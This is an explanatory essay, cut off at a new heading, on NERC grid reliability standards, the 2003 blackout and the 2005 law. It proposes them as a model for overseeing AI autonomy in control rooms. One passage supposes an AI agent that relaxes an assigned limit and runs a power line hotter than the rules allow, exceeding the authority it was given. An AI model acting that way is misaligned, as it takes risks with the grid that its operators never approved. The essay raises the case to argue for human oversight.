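# Mandatory NERC reliability standards as a model for overseeing AI autonomy

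## What are NERC standards, and what would it mean to copy them for AI?

NERC reliability standards are binding technical rules for North America's high-voltage electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that grew out of the electricity industry, writes them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, must approve them before they become binding in the United States. They cover how companies plan and run the grid, protect it from physical and computer attacks, and prepare for emergencies. NERC's rules were voluntary until Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people. Some writers on AI policy now propose a similar body for artificial intelligence.

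### How a grid stays in balance

The bulk-power system is the part of the grid that carries electricity between regions. It consists of high-voltage lines, large power plants and the control systems that run them, and excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage wires that reach homes and shops. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes three separate networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections; NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) counts Quebec as a fourth. The generators within each network turn in step, so engineers treat the whole interconnection as one large machine.

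Power plants have to produce electricity at the instant customers use it, and the speed of the generators shows whether supply is keeping up with demand. In North America the normal speed corresponds to a frequency of 60 hertz (cycles per second). The generators slow down and frequency falls when customers draw more than the plants supply, and frequency rises when they draw less. NERC compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. Once several towns connect their tanks, the level is the same for all of them, and a failed pump in one town lowers it a little everywhere.

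Several layers of control keep the grid's frequency steady. Governors, devices fitted to most generators, feed in more energy within seconds when frequency drops. Software called automatic generation control then keeps adjusting plants to follow demand. People schedule the plants in advance, typically hour by hour, and handle whatever the automatic layers cannot. If frequency falls very low, automatic equipment cuts off power to blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

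The industry divides this work by territory. A balancing authority, which may be a single utility or a regional grid operator, matches supply and demand within its own area. Its staff monitor area control error, which combines the gap between actual and scheduled flows across the area's borders with the small share each area must contribute to correcting the common frequency. Suppose an area has arranged to import 100 megawatts, but 130 are flowing in while frequency is exactly 60 hertz. Its error is minus 30 megawatts because it is taking power from its neighbours that it did not arrange, and its operators must raise generation, buy more power or reduce demand.

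### Why one company's error can black out its neighbours

Grid operators usually cannot choose which line electricity takes, because the devices for doing so are too expensive for general use. Power spreads over every available path, with more flowing along the paths that oppose it less. The current heats the lines, which makes them stretch and sag. If a line sags too close to a tree, it short-circuits and protective equipment disconnects it. Its load immediately shifts to the remaining lines, regardless of who owns them.

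In a simplified example, three identical lines carry 900 megawatts between two regions, 300 on each, and each can safely carry 400. If a tree knocks out one line, the other two carry 450 each, 50 more than is safe. If one of those then sags and disconnects, the last line has to carry all 900 megawatts, more than twice its limit, and will soon disconnect too. This chain of failures is called a cascading outage. The customers who lose power may belong to a different company from the one that failed to trim the tree.

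The main defence is a rule called N-1, which requires operators to run the system so that losing its most important line or generator leaves everything else within limits. In the example, N-1 caps the transfer at 800 megawatts, because losing one line would leave the other two carrying 400 each. The region gives up a third of its nominal capacity of 1,200 megawatts as a cushion, which also benefits its neighbours. After a loss, operators must also prepare for the next one. At the time of the 2003 blackout, NERC policy gave them at most 30 minutes to do so, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. With two lines left, they would have to cut the transfer from 800 megawatts to 400.

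System operators, certified staff who work in control rooms around the clock, make these decisions. In 2004, North America had about 140 operating areas, with 18 reliability coordinators overseeing wider regions. An operator monitors frequency, voltages and line loadings on screens, and uses software to check what effect the next failure would have. If a line is heavily loaded, the operator usually tells some power plants to produce less and others to produce more. The operator may also telephone a neighbouring control room for help or, as a last resort, deliberately cut off some customers.

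### Who writes the rules and who must follow them

The industry founded NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout in the Northeast. In 2006 FERC certified it as the electric reliability organization (ERO), the legal role that the 2005 Act created. NERC drafts standards in a process open to companies and other interested parties, monitors compliance and publishes assessments of the grid's condition. It also works in Canada and a small part of Mexico, where FERC has no jurisdiction.

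FERC is an independent federal agency that regulates the interstate transmission of electricity. It can approve a proposed standard or remand it (return it to NERC for more work). It can also issue a directive ordering NERC to submit a new or changed standard on a stated matter, but it does not write the text itself. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, the agency also reviews penalties and may open its own enforcement actions.

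NERC delegates most audits and enforcement to six regional entities, each responsible for part of the continent. They audit and spot-check companies, investigate disturbances, and make the first assessment when a company breaks a standard. FERC must approve the delegation agreements.

Registered entities are the companies and public bodies that, by NERC's definition, the law requires to register and comply. NERC lists each one by function, such as generator owner, transmission operator or balancing authority, and each standard names the functions it binds. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by two FERC lawyers in a personal capacity, reports that there are usually between 1,200 and 1,400 registered entities, but that the number recently rose to more than 1,800. It attributes the rise to FERC's push to register wind and solar plants and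 similar resources.

### What "supervised self-regulation" means

In supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's oversight. This falls between two more familiar arrangements, voluntary codes and direct regulation. Under a voluntary code, a trade association publishes rules and relies on its members' goodwill, and a company that ignores them risks disapproval or, at worst, expulsion. NERC worked much like that before 2005, relying on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Under direct regulation, a government agency writes the rules, inspects companies and punishes violations itself.

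The grid arrangement combines industry drafting, as in a voluntary code, with the legal force of direct regulation. Engineers from the companies that must comply help write the standards, but once FERC approves a standard, companies cannot opt out and can be fined for violating it. First and Faugust trace much of this design to the self-regulatory bodies that police securities trading under the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

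Accounts differ on how closely the government supervises NERC. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) describes a range of arrangements, from a single firm setting its own rules, through industry bodies, to "meta-regulation", in which the state oversees the industry's rule-making. Many accounts place NERC at the state-supervised end. The paper nonetheless calls it a self-regulatory organization, because the law requires FERC to defer to NERC to a considerable degree and because, in its view, the layers of private governance far outweigh the public part. First and Faugust, by contrast, describe federal oversight as significant. A country that copied the arrangement for AI would still have to decide how strong to make the supervisor.

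NERC's leaders have defended self-regulation by appealing to the physics of the grid. Rick Sergel, a former NERC president whom Macey and colleagues quote, argued that every owner of grid equipment has an interest in its neighbours' reliability, since trouble on one system affects the next. The three-line example supports his point that the danger is shared. But it also shows that owners are tempted to let others pay for the safety margin, which is a reason to make the rules binding.

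### AI autonomy on one grid task

AI autonomy is the range of actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one. Scales for it predate present-day AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. For a control room, a scale with four levels is enough.

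In the example, the two surviving lines each carry 450 megawatts against a limit of 400. The remedy is to lower output by 100 megawatts at a plant on the sending side and raise it by 100 on the receiving side, which takes 50 megawatts off each line.

| Step | What the AI system does | What the system operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reports the overload and estimates how it will develop | Works out the remedy and carries it out |
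| Recommends | Proposes the 100-megawatt shift between two named plants | Accepts, changes or rejects it; no plant moves before then |
| Acts unless a person objects | Announces the shift and starts it after, say, two minutes | May stop it within the two minutes |
| Acts alone | Makes the shift and records it | Finds out afterwards and may take back control |

Other papers divide levels of autonomy in similar ways. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes systems in which a person acts as gatekeeper, systems that a person supervises and can override, and systems that run within preset limits without routine human involvement. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) adds that, at the highest level of autonomy, people must be able to resume fine-grained control after a fault.

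The uses that grid operators describe publicly tend to sit on the lower steps. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its staff. Researchers have gone further. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys AI agents for power systems, including Grid-Agent, which looks for violations of voltage and line limits and works out how to remove them. This is nearly the task in the table. But *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for such agents, reports that the few agent prototypes in the energy field still ran on simulators in August 2026.

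A system's nominal step can overstate how much control a person has. If an operator has two minutes to object but is handling six other alarms, the system in effect acts alone. Even a recommendation takes time to check. Zhang and colleagues argue that when an agent revises the dispatch of power plants through the day, a person cannot keep up with understanding and acting on every result within a fifteen-minute cycle. Any rule about autonomy would therefore have to cover staffing and time as well as the software.

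### Approving a model, or approving an authority to act

A NERC-like body for AI could approve a developer's release of a model, especially a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), or it could approve a specific system's authority to act at a specific site. For example, it could permit an AI system in a particular control room to shift up to 100 megawatts between listed plants without getting approval for each shift.

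*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from a system's capability and the setting in which it works. One utility could let a model only inform its operators, while another could let the same model act alone. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position from an engineering perspective. They would set an agent's autonomy the way engineers set protective equipment, and check it again whenever the agent's memory or tools change, which can happen while the underlying model stays the same.

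For example, suppose no permitted shift of generation relieves the overloaded lines. An agent looking for a workable answer might relax one of the limits it was given and run a line hotter than the rules allow. Zhang and colleagues class this as exercising authority that nobody granted. A developer's tests before release might show that a model is prone to do this, but they could not establish who at a given utility may decide to exceed a line's limit, or for how long.

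Proposals for an AI counterpart to NERC have mostly concerned developers. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in 2024, Christopher Covino objected that US policy was placing duties on the banks and hospitals that use AI and few on the companies that build it, and likened this to regulating drivers and ignoring carmakers. The objection has force, since a utility can hardly inspect a frontier model for hidden faults. But the statute behind NERC's standards covers the "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system, so the duties fall on the company that runs a power plant and not on the manufacturer of its turbine. A body overseeing AI would therefore stay closer to what NERC does now if it approved an AI system's authority to act than if it approved model releases, which would apply NERC's structure to a different kind of company.

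The grid's experience is relevant to both jobs, but the NERC model should be tested against each separately. Authority to act is the less discussed of the two and probably the harder. Relatively few companies develop frontier models, whereas more than 1,800 registered entities own or run parts of the grid. Each has its own equipment and staff, and one site might want different permissions for different tasks. Evidence would also be scarce. Zhang and colleagues would raise an agent's autonomy only on the basis of its record in rare operating conditions, no matter how many uneventful hours it had run, and those conditions may not occur at a single control room for years.

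## Why did voluntary grid rules fail?

### A council with no power to punish

On 9 November 1965, a protective relay disconnected one of the lines leaving a hydroelectric plant in Ontario. The remaining lines could not carry the extra load and disconnected too, and about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended closer coordination. In 1968 the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC.

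The council followed the example of an informal committee that utilities had set up in 1962 to write voluntary operating guides, according to First and Faugust. Member organisations submitted criteria for running the grid, and the council drew up common criteria from them. It could not fine a utility that ignored the common criteria, so it relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

This arrangement worked reasonably well for about three decades, largely because of how utilities earned their money. Macey and colleagues explain that a regulated monopoly could recover its reliability spending from its customers, plus a generous return. Suppose a utility spent $10 million a year on trimming trees and maintaining a spare control room. Its regulator would normally let it add the cost to customers' bills, so its shareholders lost nothing when it followed the rules, and peer pressure was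 usually enough to make it comply.

### What competition changed

In the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the high-voltage network to competing sellers of electricity. An independent power company has no captive customers, so if it spends an extra $10 million a year on reliability, it must either accept a lower profit or raise its price. Macey and colleagues point out that generators with higher costs run less often. At least until something breaks, a company that skimps on reliability has an advantage over one that does not.

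Competition also changed which companies made up the industry. Peer pressure works best among a few similar firms that expect to deal with each other for decades, but the industry increasingly included power traders, independent generators and utilities that had sold their plants. The newcomers had little reason to defer to peers who were also their competitors. *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1998), a position paper from a task force of the US Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, called the voluntary system "clearly unsustainable" under these conditions, citing the rapid growth in transactions, the diversity of interests and the focus on price. It also noted that many of the newcomers had serious concerns about how NERC represented them.

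In January 1997, NERC's board voted unanimously to make the regional councils comply with its policies, having previously asked only for their "best efforts", as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997) reported. The board explained that peer pressure would not be sufficient. But NERC was still a private body, and the Energy Department's advisers doubted that it could compel companies to obey without legislation. FERC had ordered some companies to follow NERC's rules as a condition of other approvals, but nobody had yet challenged its power to do so.

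### The blueprint of 1997 to 1999

Two expert panels worked on a replacement for the voluntary rules at about the same time. The Energy Department convened one after power failures in western states in the summer of 1996, according to a Reuters story reproduced in *Reliability TF Final Report* (1998). NERC assembled the other in August 1997.

That December, NERC's panel recommended turning the council into a new organisation with an independent board, government oversight and the authority to set and enforce standards. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Speaking of Reliability* reported that the panel suggested copying the National Association of Securities Dealers, the body through which American stockbrokers then policed themselves under a federal agency. NERC's board approved the panel's report in January 1998.

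The Energy Department's task force filled in what the government would do. Its position paper proposed that:

- FERC would choose the self-regulating body and approve its standards, or send them back with comments;
- FERC could require the body to write or change a standard;
- the standards would bind everyone using the bulk-power system, including the federal, municipal and cooperative utilities;
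- the body would impose penalties, subject to FERC's review;
- no single sector of the industry could dominate the body's governance.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board paper gave practical reasons for letting industry draft the standards. Taxpayers would pay less, the drafters would have better technical knowledge, and companies would be more likely to follow rules they had helped write. A single body could also write standards for Canada and Mexico without imposing US federal rules on them. But the paper warned that without careful oversight, such a body might focus too narrowly on its industry's interests, especially on policy questions.

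In its final report, published in September 1998, the task force concluded that opening the market to competition should not damage reliability, provided that the institutions changed. Fifteen of its 28 recommendations were about turning NERC into a self-regulatory body.

Agreement on a legal text took longer. According to First and Faugust, the two main points of dispute were the role of the regional bodies and the division of responsibility between the states and the federal government. NERC, its stakeholders and the Energy Department merged several drafts into one, and NERC's board approved the consensus text on 1 February 1999. Its supporters, who disagreed about much else in electricity policy, included the associations of investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, the independent power producers, large industrial customers, and Enron, then a major energy trader.

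Members of Congress put the text into several bills to restructure the electricity industry, including one from the Clinton administration, but none became law. By the summer of 2003, the industry had been asking for binding rules for more than four years.

### 14 August 2003

The blackout began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the company had not rigorously studied how several simultaneous failures would affect its system. The area around Cleveland and Akron was vulnerable to a collapse in voltage, the electrical pressure that drives power through the lines. FirstEnergy's voltage limits did not reflect this danger, and its regional reliability council never independently checked them.

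Early that afternoon a generating unit near Cleveland shut down, which removed some of the local support for voltage. FirstEnergy's computers began to fail at 14:14. The software that alerted operators to trouble on the network stopped working, and the operators did not realise it. The computer support staff had no effective procedure for keeping the control room informed, and the company had no backup display to show operators the state of the network.

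At 15:05 a 345,000-volt line sagged into a tree and disconnected. A second followed at 15:32 and a third at 15:41. All three were carrying less power than they were rated for, but FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, as in the three-line example, and at 15:39 the smaller 138,000-volt lines began to fail.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the region's reliability coordinator, should have noticed FirstEnergy's problems. Its staff used a program called a state estimator, which combines measurements from across the network into a single picture. The program lacked live data for a line belonging to another Ohio utility, and investigators concluded that this kept MISO from recognising the problems earlier. MISO also monitored important bottlenecks with out-of-date data, so it did not notice that FirstEnergy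 was violating the N-1 rule.

At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line, another 345,000-volt route into the area, overloaded and disconnected, turning a local failure into a cascading outage. An hour had passed since the first large line failed, twice the time NERC policy allowed for making the system secure again. FirstEnergy's operators could have cut off some customers to relieve the lines, but did not know they needed to.

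From then on, people could do very little. More large lines in Ohio disconnected about three minutes later. At 16:10:36 the failures were spreading through Michigan, and nine seconds later the Northeast had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection. By 16:12 the affected region had broken into several electrical islands, and most of it lost power.

The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. At least 265 power plants shut down. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

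FirstEnergy's alarm software could not open a switch or move a generator, so it belonged at the bottom of the four-step scale of autonomy, among systems that only inform. Its failure was still dangerous because operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. A regulator that looked only at systems with authority to act would have overlooked it.

### Which rules did the companies break?

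By April 2004 NERC had identified seven violations of its voluntary rules, which the task force listed in its final report.

| Who | What the rule required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Return the system to a safe state after losing a line | Operators did not take the necessary action after the first large line failed |
| FirstEnergy | Tell neighbouring systems about an emergency | Operators did not adequately inform them |
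| FirstEnergy | Use analysis tools to assess the state of the system | Staff did not use the state estimator or the program that tests the next possible failure |
| FirstEnergy | Have equipment that alerts operators to important changes | The equipment did not adequately alert them |
| MISO | Notify other coordinators of possible problems | MISO did not notify them |
| MISO | Use live data to monitor the live system | MISO used data that was not live |
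| MISO and PJM, the neighbouring coordinator | Have procedures for handling an overload near their shared border | They had none |

NERC's rules set no requirements for managing vegetation, although trees brought down all three of the large lines that failed first. The closest rule was a general duty to maintain policies for secure transmission, including accurate equipment ratings.

Other rules were too vague to be much use. The task force found some planning and operating requirements so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as permitting inadequate practices. Rules on operator training, backup control rooms and emergency procedures lacked measurable criteria. NERC and the industry had known about some of these gaps but were slow to close them.

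Enforcement was even weaker. Regional councils audited companies with varying thoroughness, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. MISO also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the necessary agreement, though the task force thought MISO should have issued instructions anyway.

The task force made 46 recommendations. The first was to make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, with penalties for violations, and it urged Congress to pass the pending reliability provisions. The second was to fund NERC through a source approved by regulators, because NERC and the regional councils relied on money from the companies they oversaw. Later recommendations included enforceable standards for keeping trees clear of lines and a faster process for writing standards.

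The task force seems right to have gone beyond penalties. A fine for breaking NERC's 2003 rules would have given FirstEnergy a reason to use its analysis tools and call its neighbours. It would have done less to keep trees away from power lines, because no rule set a minimum distance. The task force wrote only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

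The blackout also only partly supports the warnings about competition. The task force concluded that restructuring the industry had not caused it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada's *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006), though the governments thought the concern serious enough to study further. FirstEnergy's main failures were in maintenance, planning and training, which a monopoly can also neglect. MISO's limited authority was more closely connected to restructuring, which had separated the ownership of lines from responsibility for overseeing them. The experts of the 1990s were probably right that competition would strain a voluntary system, but the 2003 blackout is better evidence that such a system could not correct a careless member, whatever made it careless.

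### Did the blackout create the law?

The blackout, usually credited with giving the United States its mandatory standards, affected their timing but not their content. NERC's board had approved the consensus text four and a half years before the blackout, and Congress adopted it "almost verbatim" in August 2005, according to First and Faugust. They credit the blackout with creating the political momentum the text had lacked.

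Even after the 2003 blackout, Congress took almost two years to pass the reliability law. When the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its final report in April 2004, the reliability provisions were still pending as parts of two larger bills.

Experts designed the new system partly in response to the western outages of 1996, which had prompted the Energy Department's task force. A much larger blackout later persuaded Congress to adopt the design. Large blackouts do not always lead to binding rules, however, since the blackout of 1965 led to a council that could not punish anyone.

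The blackout is a single case, and nobody can know whether Congress would have acted without it. It offers some support for expecting strict AI rules only after a disaster, but much less for waiting until then to write them. Lawmakers in a hurry tend to use text that is already written, and most current AI proposals concern the release of frontier models. If an AI agent with too much authority blacked out a city, Congress might well pass a law on model releases that did not address the utility's decision to grant that authority.

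An investigation would also be harder. NERC could name seven violations because the industry had spent 35 years writing down how to run a grid. No comparable rules cover how much an AI system in a control room may do alone. If the utility had kept good records, investigators could reconstruct what an agent did, but they would have no agreed standard for judging the decision to let it act.

Delaying oversight could also do more harm with frontier models than with AI in grid control rooms. A control room accident would probably be expensive, visible and mostly reversible, like the 2003 blackout, so a regulator could learn from it. Some of the disasters people fear from frontier models would be irreversible, and the grid offers no precedent for learning from those. Even on the grid, the delay after February 1999 did little to improve the law, because Congress eventually passed nearly the same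 text.

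## What did the Energy Policy Act of 2005 change?

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 (16 U.S.C. § 824o) to the Federal Power Act, the main US law on wholesale electricity. Section 215 made reliability standards binding on all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system in the United States, except in Alaska and Hawaii. These include federal agencies, city utilities and cooperatives, many of which FERC had never regulated before. The section also split the power to make standards between a private organisation and FERC, so that neither can create a binding standard alone.

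### What the organisation had to show

Under the Act, which did not name NERC, anyone could apply to become the electric reliability organization (ERO), and FERC could certify one applicant. To be certified, the applicant had to be able to develop and enforce standards that provide "an adequate level of reliability", and its own rules had to meet several conditions.

The first requirement was that the organization be independent of the companies it would regulate. But those companies employ most of the people who know how to run a grid, so Congress also required fair stakeholder representation in choosing the directors and balanced decision-making in the committees. NERC has an independent board, and industry specialists work in the committees below it.

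The ERO also had to spread its charges fairly among end users, the people and businesses that use electricity. First and Faugust note that FERC now approves NERC's budget every year.

The remaining conditions required the ERO to give notice of proposed standards, take public comments, balance the interests involved, and impose penalties impartially. The ERO cannot loosen these procedures by itself, because FERC must approve any change. FERC may also propose changes. Congress specified that the ERO is not a government agency, which leaves open a constitutional question about how much power a private body may hold.

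### What a standard can require

A reliability standard may cover operating existing equipment, protecting it against cyberattack, and designing planned additions. Its purpose is to keep the grid within its limits so that a sudden disturbance or unexpected failure does not cause instability or a cascading outage.

A standard cannot require anyone to enlarge a facility or build new lines or power plants. In the earlier three-line example, a standard could require operators to limit the transfer to 800 megawatts, but it could not require the owners to build a fourth line. Section 215 also does not authorize FERC or the ERO to set standards for the safety of equipment or the adequacy of supply, meaning whether a region has enough power plants. States may act on these matters as long as they do not contradict a reliability standard, and FERC settles disputes over whether they do.

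The Act defines the bulk-power system to include the "control systems" needed to operate the network. An AI system with authority to shift generation would probably fall within this definition. The utility that gave the system this authority, not the model's developer, would have to comply with the standards.

### How FERC and NERC share the power

FERC may approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. First and Faugust observe that this test combines phrases from older parts of the Federal Power Act that did not concern reliability. FERC explained the test further in Order 672, the rule it issued in February 2006 to carry out section 215. A standard should have a stated reliability goal and a technically sound way to achieve it, make clear who must do what, and include a way to tell whether a company has complied. It need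 not require the best available practice, and its drafters may consider cost. But FERC warned NERC against compromises that merely reflected the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice.

FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when it reviews a standard's content. It owes NERC no deference on how a standard affects competition, where an industry body might favour its members. Congress did not define "due weight", and FERC decided in Order 672 that the phrase creates no presumption in NERC's favour, so NERC must justify each proposal. FERC added in 2010 that it cannot give weight to technical reasoning that NERC does not explain.

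If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must remand the standard to NERC. Remand lets FERC block weak standards but not make NERC address a danger it has neglected, so Congress also let FERC issue directives, on its own initiative or after a complaint. FERC's regulations allow it to set a deadline for NERC's response.

A detailed enough directive comes close to rewriting the standard. Industry groups complained that FERC's instructions were too prescriptive and ignored NERC's expertise. The dispute peaked in March 2010, when FERC ordered NERC to change its rules so that a stakeholder vote could not prevent NERC from complying with a directive. NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC was claiming the right to dictate the content of standards. FERC replied that NERC had to respond to directives but could choose how, and could offer an equally effective alternative.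 First and Faugust, who are FERC lawyers, think the episode clarified everyone's role, but the companies that lost the argument may disagree.

FERC has used directives far more than remands. By First and Faugust's count in 2025, it had remanded only three standards, three interpretations of standards and one definition. Between January 2007 and March 2016 it issued 819 directives, and it still issues them. In a 2025 rule on how solar, wind and battery plants should behave during disturbances, it gave NERC 12 months to clarify what evidence the owners of older plants need for an exemption. An AI oversight body with FERC's power to approve standards but not its power to issue directives would leave industry to decide which dangers the standards covered.

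### Regional entities and Canada

Section 215 lets the ERO delegate enforcement to regional entities, which may also propose standards to the ERO. These entities must meet most of the same conditions as the ERO, but their boards may consist of independent members, a balanced group of stakeholders, or a mix of both. FERC may modify a delegation agreement or give enforcement authority directly to a regional entity.

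Congress gave extra weight to proposals from a regional entity that covers a whole interconnection. When such an entity proposes a standard for its own interconnection, NERC must presume the standard is sound unless someone shows otherwise, and FERC must give due weight to the entity's expertise. FERC can still remand such a standard, and in 2010 it remanded one from the western regional entity because it found the supporting evidence inadequate.

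The first eight regional entities largely took over the territories of the old voluntary councils. The entities for Florida and for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, have since dissolved and transferred oversight of their companies to the remaining six.

Congress could not bind Canadian companies, so it required the ERO to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico and urged the President to negotiate agreements with both governments. Canadian authorities have since recognised NERC as the ERO through parallel arrangements, and NERC has signed memoranda of understanding with the provinces and the federal Canadian Energy Regulator. FERC's approval therefore makes a standard binding in New York, but in Ontario the standard takes effect under Canadian law.

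The United States and Canada still have to coordinate because they share a network. NERC filed its first standards with FERC and Canadian authorities at the same time. A working group of Canadian federal, provincial and territorial officials worried about how a FERC remand would affect standards that companies already followed voluntarily, and suggested conditional approval instead.

### From the Act to the first binding standards

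The Act became law on 8 August 2005 and gave FERC 180 days to write the rules implementing section 215. FERC issued Order 672 on 3 February 2006, one day before the deadline. NERC submitted its standards that April. FERC did not certify NERC until July, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007).

FERC ruled on NERC's 107 proposed standards on 16 March 2007 in Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). It approved 83 and held back 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also ordered NERC to improve 56 of the 83 approved standards. First and Faugust count more than 330 directives in the order.

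FERC made some standards binding while ordering NERC to fix them. It reasoned that companies already followed most of these standards voluntarily, and that a remand would leave no standards in place while NERC revised them. One critic argued that section 215 does not provide for conditional approval. FERC answered that approving a standard and then issuing a directive about it were separate actions, and that the statute permits both. It also told NERC and the regional entities to focus at first on the most serious violations.

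The order was due to take effect on 4 June 2007. FERC (2007) moved the date to 18 June after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, determined that the law on congressional review of new rules required a later date. The change from voluntary to binding standards had taken just over 22 months. It was that quick because NERC already had a set of written standards to submit, most of them in daily use, whereas an organisation overseeing AI autonomy would not have such a set.

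### Which companies the standards cover

Congress defined the bulk-power system broadly and did not define a "user" of it. NERC used a narrower definition, the "bulk electric system", which generally began at 100 kilovolts (kV). In Order 693 FERC considered widening NERC's definition. Municipal utilities protested that this could bring hundreds of small organisations that have little effect on the grid under the standards, and FERC accepted NERC's definition for "an initial period".

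In June 2007, the month the standards took effect, lightning struck at or near a substation in Queens, New York. Six 138 kV lines and five generators disconnected, and 137,000 customers lost power. The standards did not cover these lines, even though they were well above NERC's general threshold of 100 kV. NERC's definition let each region adjust that threshold, and the regional entity for the Northeast had allowed the lines to count as local distribution. Three other regions had their own variations. In 2010 FERC directed NERC to revise the definition and recommended ending the regional discretion. It approved the new version in 2012.

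New York State challenged the result as an intrusion on local distribution. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2015, partly because the 100 kV threshold was a starting point and exceptions could be requested. The court relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a similar challenge might be harder for FERC to defeat today.

### Small plants that fail together

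Under the revised definition, a power plant connected at 100 kV or more generally had to register if it had a generator larger than 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or a total capacity above 75 MVA. An MVA measures a generator's size and is roughly comparable to a megawatt. NERC could also register a smaller plant that was important to reliability, but it normally judged each plant individually.

Solar, wind and battery plants exposed the limits of this approach. They connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output into alternating current. When a short circuit elsewhere briefly disturbs the voltage, an inverter's settings determine how it reacts. Some inverters disconnect, while others stay connected but stop supplying power, sometimes for several minutes. Plants with similar inverters and settings may do this at the same time.

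Suppose a region has twenty solar plants of 50 MVA each. None would have had to register under the old threshold, yet together they can produce about as much as a large nuclear reactor. Operators following the N-1 rule would treat them as twenty separate minor risks, even though one short circuit could take them all offline.

The first documented large case occurred during the Blue Cut Fire in California in August 2016. FERC's November 2022 order (Federal Register, 2022) counted at least 11 more, and the 12 events had an average loss of about 1,000 megawatts. In a disturbance near Los Angeles in July 2020, unregistered plants accounted for 112 of the roughly 1,000 megawatts lost. In four California events in 2021, their share ranged from almost 10% to almost 30%, and it may have been higher because investigators left out plants that lost 10 megawatts or less.

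Registered plants therefore caused most of the known losses, so registering the rest could not solve the problem alone. The standards did not yet deal properly with inverters, and FERC began a separate proceeding to change them. The stronger argument for registration was that NERC lacked information about the small plants. Their owners did not have to answer its questions, and after the 2021 events some chose not to, so NERC could not fully establish the causes. A study of the western grid had data for only about half of the solar capacity connected to the bulk-power system. NERC had also tried alerts and voluntary guidelines, and acknowledged that they had not fixed the most common faults.

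FERC found that these plants should register if they had a material effect on the grid in aggregate, whatever their individual size. It gave NERC 90 days to submit a plan. After FERC approved the plan, NERC would have 12 months to change its criteria, 24 to identify the owners and operators, and 36 to register them and have them comply. FERC let NERC choose the threshold and apply only some of the standards to the smaller plants.

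FERC approved the new criteria on 27 June 2024. According to NERC's *Petition for Approval of Revised GO and GOP Definitions*, they cover inverter-based plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 MVA that deliver their power to a common connection point at 60 kV or more. All twenty plants in the example would now have to register. NERC estimated that the criteria would cover about 97.5% of the inverter-based resources on the bulk-power system. The criteria still exclude rooftop panels and other equipment on local distribution networks, though First and Faugust think FERC could one day extend the same reasoning to some of this equipment, and even to very large consumers of electricity.

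The process was slow. As a member of FERC, Danly supported the 2022 order but feared that action on urgent problems was taking too long (*Commissioner James Danly Statement*, 2022). FERC's 2024 order, quoted in Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, set May 2026 as the date for existing standards to start binding the newly covered plants, almost ten years after the Blue Cut Fire.

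The inverter case shows that a regulator can base coverage on combined effect as well as individual size. FERC ordered wider registration because of the plants' combined effect. NERC then proposed a threshold based on capacity and voltage, and the resulting rule still lets a lone 19 MVA plant stay unregistered. A size threshold is probably sensible, because an owner can easily check a plant's capacity and voltage but could hardly calculate its share of a regional risk.

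AI autonomy could raise the same problem. Suppose thirty small utilities each let an AI agent shift up to 20 megawatts without asking anyone. Each permission looks harmless, but if all the agents run on the same model, they might misread a disturbance in the same way and move 600 megawatts at once. A regulator would miss this risk if it exempted small permissions. If it reviewed only model releases, it wouldn't know how many control rooms had let the model act on its own. To find out, it would need to keep a register of those permissions and require utilities to answer questions after an incident. FERC could justify its 2022 order with a dozen documented disturbances, but regulators would have to base the first threshold for AI agents mostly on simulations.

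## How is a standard written, and how long does it take?

### From request to enforcement

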